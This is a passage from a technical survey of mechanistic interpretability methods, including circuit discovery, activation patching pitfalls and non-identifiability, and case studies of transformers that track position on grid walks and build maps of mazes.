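Even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections between components, too many to examine by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) automates the search. Its algorithm starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from the contrasting prompt. If this changes the output distribution by less than a fixed threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller one.

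Testing each connection separately is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

effect of swapping o for o′ ≈ (o′ − o) · ∂m/∂o

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between o and o′, which often isn't true. Integrated gradients refines the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between them.

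The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, provides a way to compare such methods. Arad and colleagues used it to run a competition with models of up to eight billion parameters. Each entry supplied nine circuits per task, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the network. The main error score is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so 0 is perfect. The last column below shows scores from InterpBench, whose models have built-in circuits. These scores use a different scale, on which higher is better.

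| Method | Error: GPT-2, names task | Error: Qwen-2.5, names task | Error: Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Score: known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, contrasting prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
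| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

On the names task, the best methods reproduce the model's preferences almost exactly. They do much worse on hard questions, and a method that works on one model doesn't always work on another. One entry, which scored whole paths from input to output, had an error of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task. Some improvements came from combining several methods, and others from repeatedly resampling the data and dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples.

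The last column matters more than the small errors. Attribution patching with mean values matches GPT-2's behaviour far less well than the version with contrasting prompts, but it is slightly better at finding the known circuit. The two results come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat high faithfulness as proof that a method has found the right components.

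None of these tasks involves navigation. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest using automated discovery to study the unexplained middle layers of their grid model.

### Backup components

Networks can compensate for damage. In the names task, when researchers ablate a name mover head, another head that is normally inactive starts to copy the name, so the ablated head looks less important than it is.

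Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the compensation is usually partial. They cite a study in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and the backups restore 1.4 after its removal, the experiment still detects a drop of 0.6. Direct logit attribution on the undamaged run would show the full 2.0. When two components can replace each other, patching clean activations into a contrasting run can reveal each of them. Single ablations, however, would not detect components that have perfect duplicates in the network.

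Some heads work against the correct answer, so a circuit that omits half of the helpful heads and all of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance. Conmy and colleagues measured the change in the entire output distribution partly for this reason, since a circuit also scores worse on that measure when it is too confident. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the measure also picks up variation unrelated to the task, and they regard the problem of harmful heads as unsolved.

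### Results that depend on the metric

A patch can raise the logit difference simply by breaking the model. In the contrasting run of the grid example, the logit of ef is 3.0 higher than the logit of ab. A patch that broke the model and left the two logits equal would bring the difference to 0, for a normalised effect of (0 + 3.0) / 7.0 = 0.43. That looks like a partial recovery of the right position, so researchers should check that the logit of ab has risen, not just that the logit of ef has fallen.

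Probabilities are also flawed because, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy credits only the component that moves the right answer into first place. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of metric affects which heads researchers discover. In the names task with swapped names, the logit difference detected both heads known to suppress the answer, while probability detected only one.

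The results also depend on how researchers create the contrasting run. An older method adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words. When Zhang and Nanda used it to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the effects of the MLP layers peaked around layer 16. When they instead replaced the words with similar ones, the peak almost disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. In the names task, it made a helpful head appear harmful.

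Both papers recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking several metrics. These are sensible defaults, but any patching result still depends on the particular prompts and metric used.

### Can a patch create the pathway it finds?

Patching a whole head moves everything in it at once. To isolate one quantity, such as the east–west coordinate, researchers patch only along a direction v of length 1. If p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations onto v, the patched activation is

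h_B′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching along a direction can mislead. Suppose one direction, v₁, differs between the two walks, but no later layer reads it. Another direction, v₂, could change the answer, but has the same value in both walks. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the answer. But if the walks differ by 4 along v₁, then along the combination v = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 they differ by p_A − p_B = 4/√2, and patching along v adds 2 along v₁ and 2 along v₂. The change along v₂ alters the answer, so v looks like the network's position code, although the patch changed v₂ only because the walks differ along v₁, which no later layer reads.

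MLP layers contain many unread directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. The risk is greatest when researchers find v with an optimiser, as in distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until patches produce the answers that a candidate algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues propose removing the unread part of v and repeating the patch. If the effect mostly vanishes, they call the original result an illusion.

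Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects correct explanations. They use Makelov's own toy network, which copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output ignores the first unit and adds twice the second to the third. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. Patching that unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives the correct output, 5. After the unread part of that direction is removed, the patch gives only 1.8, so under this test the correct explanation would count as an illusion. Wu and colleagues say that activations naturally vary along unread directions as a matter of geometry.

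Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. In the contested MLP layers, the patches produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, though the model gets 91.6% right without patching. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on shifts in the logit difference, which can be large even when few answers change.

The reply shows that the test is unreliable, but a patch can still activate something the network never uses in that way. For navigation, it seems reasonable to patch the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues argue is less prone to this problem than the inside of an MLP layer. It also seems reasonable to use difference-in-means directions, which are safer than optimised ones because a direction with the same average in both conditions contributes nothing to the difference.

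### One network, many explanations

All these objections concern single experiments. A more fundamental one is that a network can pass every test for several incompatible explanations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. They then started from two candidate algorithms, searched for places where interventions matched them, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

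As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

These numbers are not counts of distinct algorithms, because the same algorithm in different neurons is counted as a separate explanation. XOR also has only four noise-free inputs, so many explanations can fit. The researchers found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four. A navigating network has to be right on an enormous number of walks, which should rule out more explanations. But nobody has shown that only one remains, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to demonstrate it.

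Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important assumption is that each layer's activation still determines the whole input. A powerful enough map can then recover the input, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map itself carries out the algorithm's computation, much as the non-linear probes in Othello did their own computation.

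In experiments by Sutter and colleagues on the names task, non-linear maps matched an algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close only once the models had been trained. Restricting the search to linear maps therefore makes the test informative, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues add that their proof guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and that this map may have to overfit badly. It is therefore still worth testing a map on new inputs.

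### Evidence that narrows the choice

The best way to tell two algorithms apart is to find an intervention that would make them give different answers. In the square walk, a network might add up all four moves again at NORTH, or it might take the position it already held at gh and add one step. Changing the position stored at gh can distinguish these procedures, because the answer should change with it if the network updates a stored position, but stay the same if it adds up all the moves again. Patching the position at NORTH can't distinguish them, because both produce the same result there.

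*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why such experiments are needed. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper gives two reasons why the same behaviour can have many explanations. The first is that probes and similar methods may fit the data in many ways, which can be addressed by seeking simpler or more restricted explanations. The second, which affects causal methods, is that a network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour. Only more targeted interventions help with this second problem.

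The same paper recommends extending the untrained-network control from probes to every other method. The control can also be a network with a single block of layers randomised, or a checkpoint from early in training. If distributed alignment search finds a position code in a grid model that has not yet learned to navigate, finding the same code in the trained model is weak evidence that the model uses it.

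Researchers should also check that repeating the analysis yields a similar circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that the measured effect of a component varies widely between inputs, and that small changes in the data or settings can yield very different circuits. Averaging over more walks helps, but researchers should also report the spread. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that researchers often scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go, which makes a single score from a fixed sample misleading. It proposes error bounds that remain valid however long the search continues.

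The weights provide separate evidence. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation patching shows where information takes effect during a run, while evidence about the parameters shows where it originates. If a head is thought to copy node names, its output-value matrix should raise the logit of whichever name it receives. Researchers can check this for every name in the vocabulary without choosing any prompts, so the result can't depend on which walks they picked.

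Sometimes a network contains more than one mechanism, and the choice shouldn't be narrowed to one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied existing methods to a mixture of two tasks that a model handles differently, and found a single faithful circuit that merged both. It proposes grouping the examples by how the model appears to process them, then searching for a circuit in each group. Grid walks are an obvious place to try this, since Baumgartner's model seems to use a shortcut for there-and-back walks that it doesn't rely on for longer loops.

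## How does a model trained on grid walks keep track of where it is?

The 4×4 grid walks used as examples so far follow a study by Baumgartner and colleagues, who applied most of the methods described above to three small models. They concluded that a model trained on random walks builds a map of the grid, while models trained to find shortest paths keep relying on the list of moves. The evidence that the random-walk model builds a map is stronger than the evidence that the shortest-path models work differently.

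### Three ways to train on the same grid

All three models have the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters, and each was trained on a million grids with fresh node names. The random-walk model learned to predict the tokens of 120-step walks, which is about the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit all 16 nodes.

The Hamiltonian model learned to plan a shortest path between a start and a goal, which its prompt gives after a Hamiltonian walk, a walk that visits every node exactly once. Neighbouring nodes may be far apart in the walk, so the model often can't copy the path from the prompt. The third model is the Hamiltonian model after further training on prompts with random walks of 10 to 50 steps. These shorter walks may leave parts of the grid unvisited, but they include every node that lies on a valid shortest path.

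### A dip at eleven steps

When given a direction, the random-walk model always predicts the next node correctly. When it must also choose the direction, it is right 98.3% of the time. It also reaches 98.3% on next-step prediction on 5×5 grids, although it was trained only on 4×4 grids. This would be hard to do by memorising walks. The model also completes every Hamiltonian cycle correctly, but this is weaker evidence because the answer is always the first name in the walk, which a model could copy.

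Accuracy depends on the length of the walk so far. It is 100% after two or three steps, falls to 71% at around 11 steps, and climbs back above 96% beyond 30. To find out why, Baumgartner and colleagues measured the model's preference for going back the way it came:

B = z(reverse) − average z(other legal moves)

where z is the logit of a direction. B is 0.114 at two or three steps, 0.029 at around 11, and close to zero in long walks. The researchers infer that the model starts with a crude habit of reversing and later switches to a map, and that the dip marks the change.

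However, a logit gap of 0.114 makes going back only about 12% more probable than a typical alternative. A perfect predictor would have a larger bias. Suppose a walker has just moved east and is equally likely to be in any of the 12 cells that such a move can reach. Going back west is always legal, while any other move might run into the edge. If the walker chooses at random among the legal moves, the probabilities are 0.33 for west, 0.24 each for north and south, and 0.19 for east, which gives a B of about 0.4. We should therefore expect a preference for reversing from any model that doesn't yet represent where the edges are, and the preference needn't come from a separate habit.

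The dip is harder to explain. Going back is always legal and leads to a node that the model has just read, so a model that always went back would score 100% at every length. At 11 steps, the model seems to have lost most of its preference for going back without yet being able to locate the edges reliably. That fits a switch between two strategies, but it also fits a single strategy that works poorly with little information. If walks can start anywhere, the walker's absolute position is often uncertain until the walk has crossed the whole grid in both directions, so accuracy should improve with longer walks even if the procedure never changes.

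### Coordinates by layer 8

Baumgartner and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict a node's coordinates from the activation vector at the node's name. R² rises from 0.15 at layer 1 to 0.93 at layer 8. On this grid, an R² of 0.93 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 cells along each axis. At layer 7, the first two principal components of the vectors already arrange the nodes as a grid.

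In layers 11 and 12, nodes instead cluster by their affordances, the moves that are legal from them. The four corners form separate clusters, edge nodes group by the moves they share, and the four central nodes, where every move is legal, form a single cluster. This makes sense because the researchers took the vectors at node names, where the next token is a direction, and the legal moves are more useful for predicting it than the exact cell. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a similar progression in much smaller transformers, from position in an early layer to the probabilities of the next move near the output.

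Fresh names make the probe result more convincing than it would be on a single fixed grid. The researchers don't report whether they tested the probe on new walks, and a probe with 768 weights per coordinate can badly overfit the 500 examples they used per layer. But overfitting alone can't explain the improvement across layers, since a probe flexible enough to fit anything would have done just as well at layer 1. The researchers didn't test the probe on held-out cells, so it is mainly the principal components that suggest a grid layout rather than 16 separate labels.

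It is also unclear why the model takes eight layers. The distance from the start along each axis is a simple count of moves, and in the smaller transformers, whose input contains only moves and no names, position is linearly readable right after the first attention block. The extra layers in GPT-2 may locate the edges or link positions to names, rather than count moves.

The probe's two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.0415, which is why the researchers call the coordinate system genuinely Cartesian. But chance would give about the same result, since the cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically around 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. More seriously, nobody shifted the model's position along these directions to see whether the predicted node changed, so the probe shows that coordinates are present by layer 8, but not that the model uses them.

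### When the past moves stop mattering

In layer 1, several attention heads at each direction token attend to the node before the current one. These heads could implement a crude rule of returning to the previous node. They match the reverse bias only loosely, because they help predict the node name that follows a direction, while B measures the model's choice of direction after a name.

To find out how long the model needs the past moves, Baumgartner and colleagues gave it walks that end by returning to the start, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the answer is aa. At the input to a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of all direction tokens except the last with zeros, leaving the node tokens alone. They repeated this for every layer:

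| Loop | Directions erased in early layers | Directions erased later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 moves (there and back) | 65% correct at layer 1 | 100% from layer 2 |
| 4 to 12 moves | near 0% | 100% from layer 8 |

The model can thus process short loops early, in its first layers, but for longer loops it depends on the direction tokens until somewhere between layers 6 and 8. The coordinate probe's accuracy peaks at the same depth, so the researchers conclude that by layer 8 the model has a map it can use without the direction tokens.

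This is suggestive, but in any transformer the past directions must stop mattering at some depth, because the prediction comes from the last token's vector alone. If the model had already written the answer aa into that vector by layer 8, erasing the directions would do no harm, with or without a map. One could check by also erasing the node tokens at layer 8. If the model could still predict aa, it would already have had the answer by then; otherwise, the later layers would still be looking something up, as they would with a map.

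Every answer in this test is the first name in the prompt, so a model could pass by repeating that name without using the directions. The near-zero scores in the early layers suggest that it doesn't, subject to the risks of zero ablation described earlier.

### Moving a direction from one walk to another

The patching experiment is the most direct evidence about any single step. Baumgartner and colleagues took two walks that end at different nodes with different directions, and copied a layer 1 vector from the final direction token of one walk to the same place in the other. For example, suppose the receiving walk is

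ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh EAST ef NORTH

The walker is at ef, and the next node is cd. If the donor walk ends in WEST, the answer should change to gh, the node west of ef. In 97.4% of trials, the model followed the donor's direction from the receiving walk's position. In 2.2%, it named the node that came next in the donor walk, and in 0.4% it did something else. The researchers give the number of trials as 100 in one place and 1,000 in another, but only 1,000 is compatible with 97.4%.

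The researchers describe what they copied inconsistently, in one place as the output of layer 1's attention heads and in another as the output of the whole layer, and the result means different things in each case. A layer's full output in the residual stream still includes the embedding of the direction word, so swapping all of it at the last token is almost the same as changing NORTH to WEST in the text, and the direction would be bound to transfer. Swapping only the attention output would leave the word NORTH in the stream, so a success rate of 97.4% would be surprising and informative. The researchers also found that patching attention outputs worked only at layer 1, which suggests that they swapped only the attention output.

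They conclude that layer 1 performs the core spatial computation and that later layers maintain and refine the result. Their results seem to contradict this. If layer 1 had already worked out the destination, the patch would have carried over the donor's destination, but this happened in only 2.2% of trials. In nearly all the others, the patch carried over a direction, which the model still had to apply to the walker's position in the receiving walk. That step must happen after layer 1, in the layers that the researchers haven't explained.

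Several heads in layer 1 can each make the transfer alone. With the other heads set to zero, six of the 12 each transferred the direction in at least 60% of 100 trials.

### The shortest-path models

The Hamiltonian model is perfect on the task it was trained for and poor at nearly everything else. It gets no paths right if the walk in the prompt has a different length. On a 5×5 grid, it finds only 3.6% of paths from one edge to the opposite edge. These paths can require four moves in the same direction, one more than a 4×4 grid allows.

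Further training on random walks helps. The fine-tuned model gets more than 97% of paths right after walks of 10 to 50 steps, and 78% of the edge-to-edge paths on a 5×5 grid. Averaged over all paths, it scores 42.2% on 5×5 grids and 17.4% on 6×6 grids. On paths longer than six moves, the most it could have seen in training, it scores 28.6%.

Neither the Hamiltonian model nor the fine-tuned model forms the clean grid found in the random-walk model. The Hamiltonian model gives nearly the same representation to nodes that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. The researchers describe the grid as 4×4, but the pairs they list, such as (0,0) and (0,2), would mirror each other on a 3×3 grid. The fine-tuned model has a noisy grid in its early and middle layers, which collapses into columns by layer 12.

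When Baumgartner and colleagues erased the past directions in these two models, accuracy recovered gradually with depth, with no jump. They take this to mean that both models keep adding up moves through all 12 layers, and that fine-tuning improved the representations without changing the algorithm. But the models differ in several ways besides the kind of walk they saw:

| | Random-walk model | Hamiltonian model | Fine-tuned model |
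|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in the prompt | 120 random steps | 16 nodes, each once | 10–50 random steps |
| Tokens that count in training | the whole walk | the shortest path | the shortest path |
| Batch size | 16 | 256 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 12 | 12, then 20 more |
| Task in the ablation test | name one node | write a shortest path | write a shortest path |
| Past directions erased | harmless from layer 8 | gradual recovery | gradual recovery |

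The difference in the ablation task could by itself explain much of the contrast. The random-walk model has to produce one name, while the others have to write a whole path, which counts as wrong if it contains any error. A planning model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete only 66% of four-step paths. Even if each step depended on the directions only up to some layer, as in the random-walk model, averaging over paths of different lengths could make the recovery look gradual. Testing the planning models only on one-move paths would be a fairer comparison.

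A model could depend on direction tokens without doing path integration, for example by using them to find out which nodes are adjacent and then chaining those connections together. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't explained mechanistically why the shortest-path models fail. Their comparison shows that the training regime affects how well a model generalises, and other work examines which part of the regime is responsible. But the comparison doesn't establish that the planning models use a different algorithm to track position.

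### Networks that have to add up their moves

It helps to compare GPT-2 with a transformer that is known to do path integration because its designers built it in. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, replaced the usual position vectors, which encode a token's place in the text, with vectors that change with each move:

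eₜ₊₁ = σ(eₜ W_a)

Here W_a is a learned matrix for the action a, such as EAST, and σ is a nonlinear function. The model's attention is also restricted so that queries and keys use only these position vectors, while values use only what the walker sees. On the square walk, the four matrices should bring e back to about where it began. The query at the last step then matches the key stored at the start, and attention returns the value stored with it, ab. The network can therefore track the walker's position (path integration) and recall what is at each position (map lookup).

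Errors accumulate as a network repeatedly updates its estimate of position. Whittington and colleagues use landmarks to correct them. When the walker sees something familiar, the network retrieves the position it stored there last time and moves its current estimate towards that position. An ordinary transformer trained on grid walks could do something similar whenever a node name reappears, which happens often on a 4×4 grid.

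After the model was trained on many environments with the same layout but different contents, some units in its position vectors responded like grid cells. Grid cells are neurons, discovered in rats, that fire when the animal is at places that form a hexagonal lattice. Other units resembled band cells, which respond in parallel stripes, and units in the memory resembled place cells, which respond in one area.

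*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why such a code suits path integration. If each place has its own cell, a step is easy to compute because the active cell and the move determine the next cell, but the network can't represent more places than it has cells. Cells that each respond in several unrelated places can encode more positions in combination, but the network needs a separate rule for each combination. Grid cells come in modules, and the cells in a module share one lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell. Within a module, a step north always leads from a given cell to the same next cell, whichever of the first cell's places the animal is in. Several modules together identify the position.

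A hexagonal pattern alone doesn't show that a network adds up moves. Dorrell and Whittington describe models that produce such patterns without path integration, for instance by compressing artificial place signals of a particular shape. These models don't produce modules of units whose patterns are shifted copies of one another, so the modules are better evidence of path integration. In GPT-2, Baumgartner and colleagues found coordinates that increase steadily across the grid and reported no lattice, though a grid four cells wide would hardly have room for one to repeat.

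The network in Whittington and colleagues has to process the moves one after another. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) avoids this because compass moves commute, meaning that EAST then NORTH leads to the same place as NORTH then EAST. Its model turns each move into a set of rotation angles, adds up the angles for all tokens in parallel, and uses the totals as positions. It gets no labels showing which tokens are moves. In training, it learned to assign almost no rotation to observations and opposite rotations to opposite moves.

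They compared it with ordinary transformers on grids 64 cells wide, scoring only returns to places already visited. The last column uses walks twice as long, on larger grids where more of the cells are empty:

| Model | Accuracy, as in training | Accuracy, longer walks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 1 layer | 46% | 39% |
| Ordinary transformer, 4 layers | 82% | 68% |
| MapFormer, 1 layer, one dimension of movement | 66% | 62% |
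| MapFormer, 1 layer, two dimensions of movement | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary transformer improves a lot with depth, which fits the idea that it uses several layers to compute what the MapFormer gets from a single sum. Its accuracy also falls on longer walks, so it hasn't learned a general procedure for adding up moves. These baselines are much smaller than GPT-2, so 12 layers might still be enough.

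### Combining moves in blocks

None of this shows how an ordinary transformer combines a long list of moves, and the best evidence on that comes from a different task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track three or five objects as they are repeatedly reordered. The model reads a list of up to 100 permutations and has to give the arrangement after each one. Unlike compass moves, permutations don't commute, so the model has to account for their order.

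The researchers worked out in advance what several algorithms would look like under probing:

| Algorithm | Layers needed for n moves | Share of arrangements a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Apply one move at a time | about n | rises steadily with depth |
| Combine all moves at once | a fixed number | all of them, after a fixed number of layers |
| Combine neighbouring moves, then neighbouring blocks | about log₂ n | roughly doubles with each layer |
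| Work out parity first, then combine blocks | about log₂ n | roughly doubles, with parity readable early |

Parity is whether the arrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach from the original. The model can compute parity by counting the odd permutations, regardless of their order, and this rules out half of the possible arrangements.

For a matching causal test, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in the list. Then, one layer at a time, they restored the original vectors over longer and longer stretches from the beginning and measured how long the stretch had to be to bring back the original answer. If the model combines blocks, that length should roughly double with each layer.

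Every model the researchers describe in detail matched one of the two block-combining algorithms, and they found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of combining everything at once. In the models that use parity, some early heads attend specifically to odd permutations. When sequences get too long, these models start getting the arrangement wrong but still get parity right. The researchers stress that a model using one of these algorithms must show the matching patterns, but that showing them doesn't prove the model uses that algorithm.

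The algorithm could vary between models that differed only in the order of their training examples, and GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. This is a problem for comparing the grid models, because Baumgartner and colleagues describe the internals of only one model for each training regime. They tried other learning rates and schedules and noticed only small differences in how fast training converged, but models can reach the same accuracy by different mechanisms. It would take several runs of each regime to show that the differences between the grid models come from the training data rather than chance.

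Tracking position on a grid is easier than tracking permutations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks by the kind of update they require, which can be writing a value once, overwriting it, changing it relative to its current value, or swapping values between variables. EAST is an update of the third kind, x = x + 1, while permutations of five objects belong to the hardest group. Transformers trained directly on that group failed to learn it even at the lengths used in training. Li and colleagues' models did learn it for sequences of about 100, perhaps because they received the correct arrangement after every step, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer sequences. A model that tracks its position on a grid may therefore fail at other kinds of state tracking.

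The permutation results narrow down what GPT-2's unexplained middle layers might be doing. A 12-layer model can't add one move per layer over a 120-step walk. It could sum all the moves at once, since their order doesn't matter, or it could combine them in blocks, so that EAST and SOUTH become a single diagonal step before being added to the rest. Changing one early move and restoring increasingly long stretches of the walk, as with the permutations, could distinguish the two methods. The stretch would double in length from layer to layer if the model combines blocks, whereas a model that sums all the moves at once would stop depending on the early part of the walk at a single depth.

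## How does a maze-solving model build a map from a list of connections?

In a grid walk, each node comes right after the move that led to it, while a maze prompt lists all the maze's connections in random order before any movement begins. Two studies by overlapping teams examined the internals of small GPT-style models to find out how they combine these connections into a map. The second study traces the first step of this process to particular attention heads and shows that the model uses the result.

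### A maze as shuffled text

Both studies generated their mazes with software that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*. A randomised depth-first search carves the passages and leaves no loops, so exactly one route connects any two cells. The software then picks an origin and a target, finds the route between them with a standard search algorithm, and writes everything out as text. A 3×3 maze might look like this, with each cell given as (row, column):

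- Connections: (1,2) ↔ (2,2) ; (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ; (1,1) ↔ (1,0) ; (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (2,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (0,1) ↔ (0,2) ; (2,0) ↔ (2,1) ; (1,2) ↔ (1,1) ;
- Origin: (0,0)
- Target: (1,0)
- Path: (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (1,1) (1,0)

The origin and target are next to each other, but the route takes five moves because no passage connects them directly. A wall appears in the text only as a missing connection, so it takes the complete list to show that there is a wall between (0,0) and (1,0).

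Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon. A loop-free maze that reaches every cell has one fewer connection than cells, so a full 6×6 maze has 35 connections and its list is 140 tokens long.

### A map that probes could read

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained the smaller of their two main models only on mazes whose corridors never fork, and the larger one on mazes with forks. On new 6×6 mazes with forks, the two models scored as follows:

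| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Path exactly correct | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| Path never crosses a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
| Path reaches the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| First step from the origin correct | 67.2% | 86.7% |
| Random step along the route correct | 92.2% | 99.2% |

Both models nearly always reach the target, but often by going through walls. On 7×7 mazes, which are larger than the full mazes in its training data, the larger model reaches the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.3% of its paths are correct. Reaching the target is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the connections.

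The best evidence of a map came from the larger model, where the wall probes described earlier could decode the maze from the activations at a single token, the one that opens the path. The probes were most accurate at layer 2 of 12 and less accurate in later layers. In the best models, they got more than 90% of the walls right.

That figure needs a baseline, because the outer walls are the same in every maze. In a full 6×6 maze, a rule that predicts a wall wherever the grid ends and a passage everywhere else is right about 65% of the time. The probes did much better, so the activation must contain information about the particular maze. However, linear probes couldn't recover a map from some models that solved mazes well. Those models may store the connections in a form that linear probes can't read, or at other tokens.

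In the smaller model, the researchers found what they call an adjacency head in one of the last layers. As the model writes out a path, this head attends mostly to cells one step away along an open passage. It also gives some attention to cells three, five or more steps away by the open route. These are probably neighbours on the other side of a wall, since a route between two neighbouring cells always has an odd number of steps. In the example maze, (1,0) is next to (0,0) but five steps away by the open route.

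These findings don't establish a single mechanism in which an early layer builds the map and an adjacency head reads it, because they come from different models. The adjacency head was in the smaller model, where the researchers found no clear linear map, and the readable map was in the larger one. The researchers also made no interventions on the head or the map, so all this evidence is correlational. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, calls the evidence for adjacency heads preliminary.

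### Gathering each connection at its semicolon

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained many models and examined two of the best, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Each has six layers, vectors of 512 numbers and about 19 million parameters. The training mazes were full 5×5 and sparser 6×6 ones. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

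The researchers began with the attention patterns in the first layer, where some heads attend from each semicolon to the token one or three places back. These two tokens are the cells of the connection that has just ended. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, as do all four of Terry's. In the example maze, the second semicolon would receive information about (0,1) and (0,0). After the first layer, each semicolon can therefore hold a summary of one connection.

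Stan's heads divide the cells like the colours of a chessboard, according to whether a cell's row and column numbers add up to an even or odd total. One head mostly copies even cells and another mostly copies odd cells. The third also mainly handles odd cells, and sometimes takes over from the second.

This division would work well because neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so every connection contains one even cell and one odd cell, and each head has exactly one cell to copy. The order of the two cells doesn't matter, because the even head copies (0,0) whether the software writes (0,0) ↔ (0,1) or (0,1) ↔ (0,0). The researchers don't give this explanation, but it follows from the geometry of the grid.

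Attention patterns don't show what information a head passes on, so Spies and colleagues also examined the weights. They multiplied each cell's embedding by each head's output-value matrix and measured the length of the resulting vector. In Stan, the head that attends to even cells produces long vectors for those cells and short ones for the rest, while the other two heads mostly do the reverse. The query-key weights split the cells in the same chessboard pattern. A separate comparison of Stan's position vectors probably explains why the heads attend one and three places back. In Terry, the pattern is less clear, and heads seem to specialise in even or odd cells only within parts of the maze.

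The vector that the heads write at a semicolon is approximately

written = Σ_h Σ_c a_hc W_h t_c

where t_c is the embedding of cell c, W_h is the output-value matrix of head h, and a_hc is the attention that head h gives to that cell. The sum covers the two cells in the connection.

This formula also suggests why it helps to keep each connection at its own semicolon. If the model added all these vectors into one, and each cell always contributed the same vector, the total would show how many passages each cell has but not which neighbours they lead to. In a square of four cells, for example, connecting the top two cells and the bottom two would give the same total as connecting the left two and the right two, because each cell is counted once either way. But the 2023 probes recovered most of a maze from one vector, so if the larger model in that study gathers its connections in the same way,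 it must do more than add them up. Neither study explains how it does this.

### Finding the connections a second time

The researchers then looked for the same information without using the attention heads. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on each model's residual stream after the first layer. A typical activation used about 21 features in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the stream with the SAE's reconstruction left the model's prediction error unchanged to two decimal places, so the features seem to preserve the information the later layers use.

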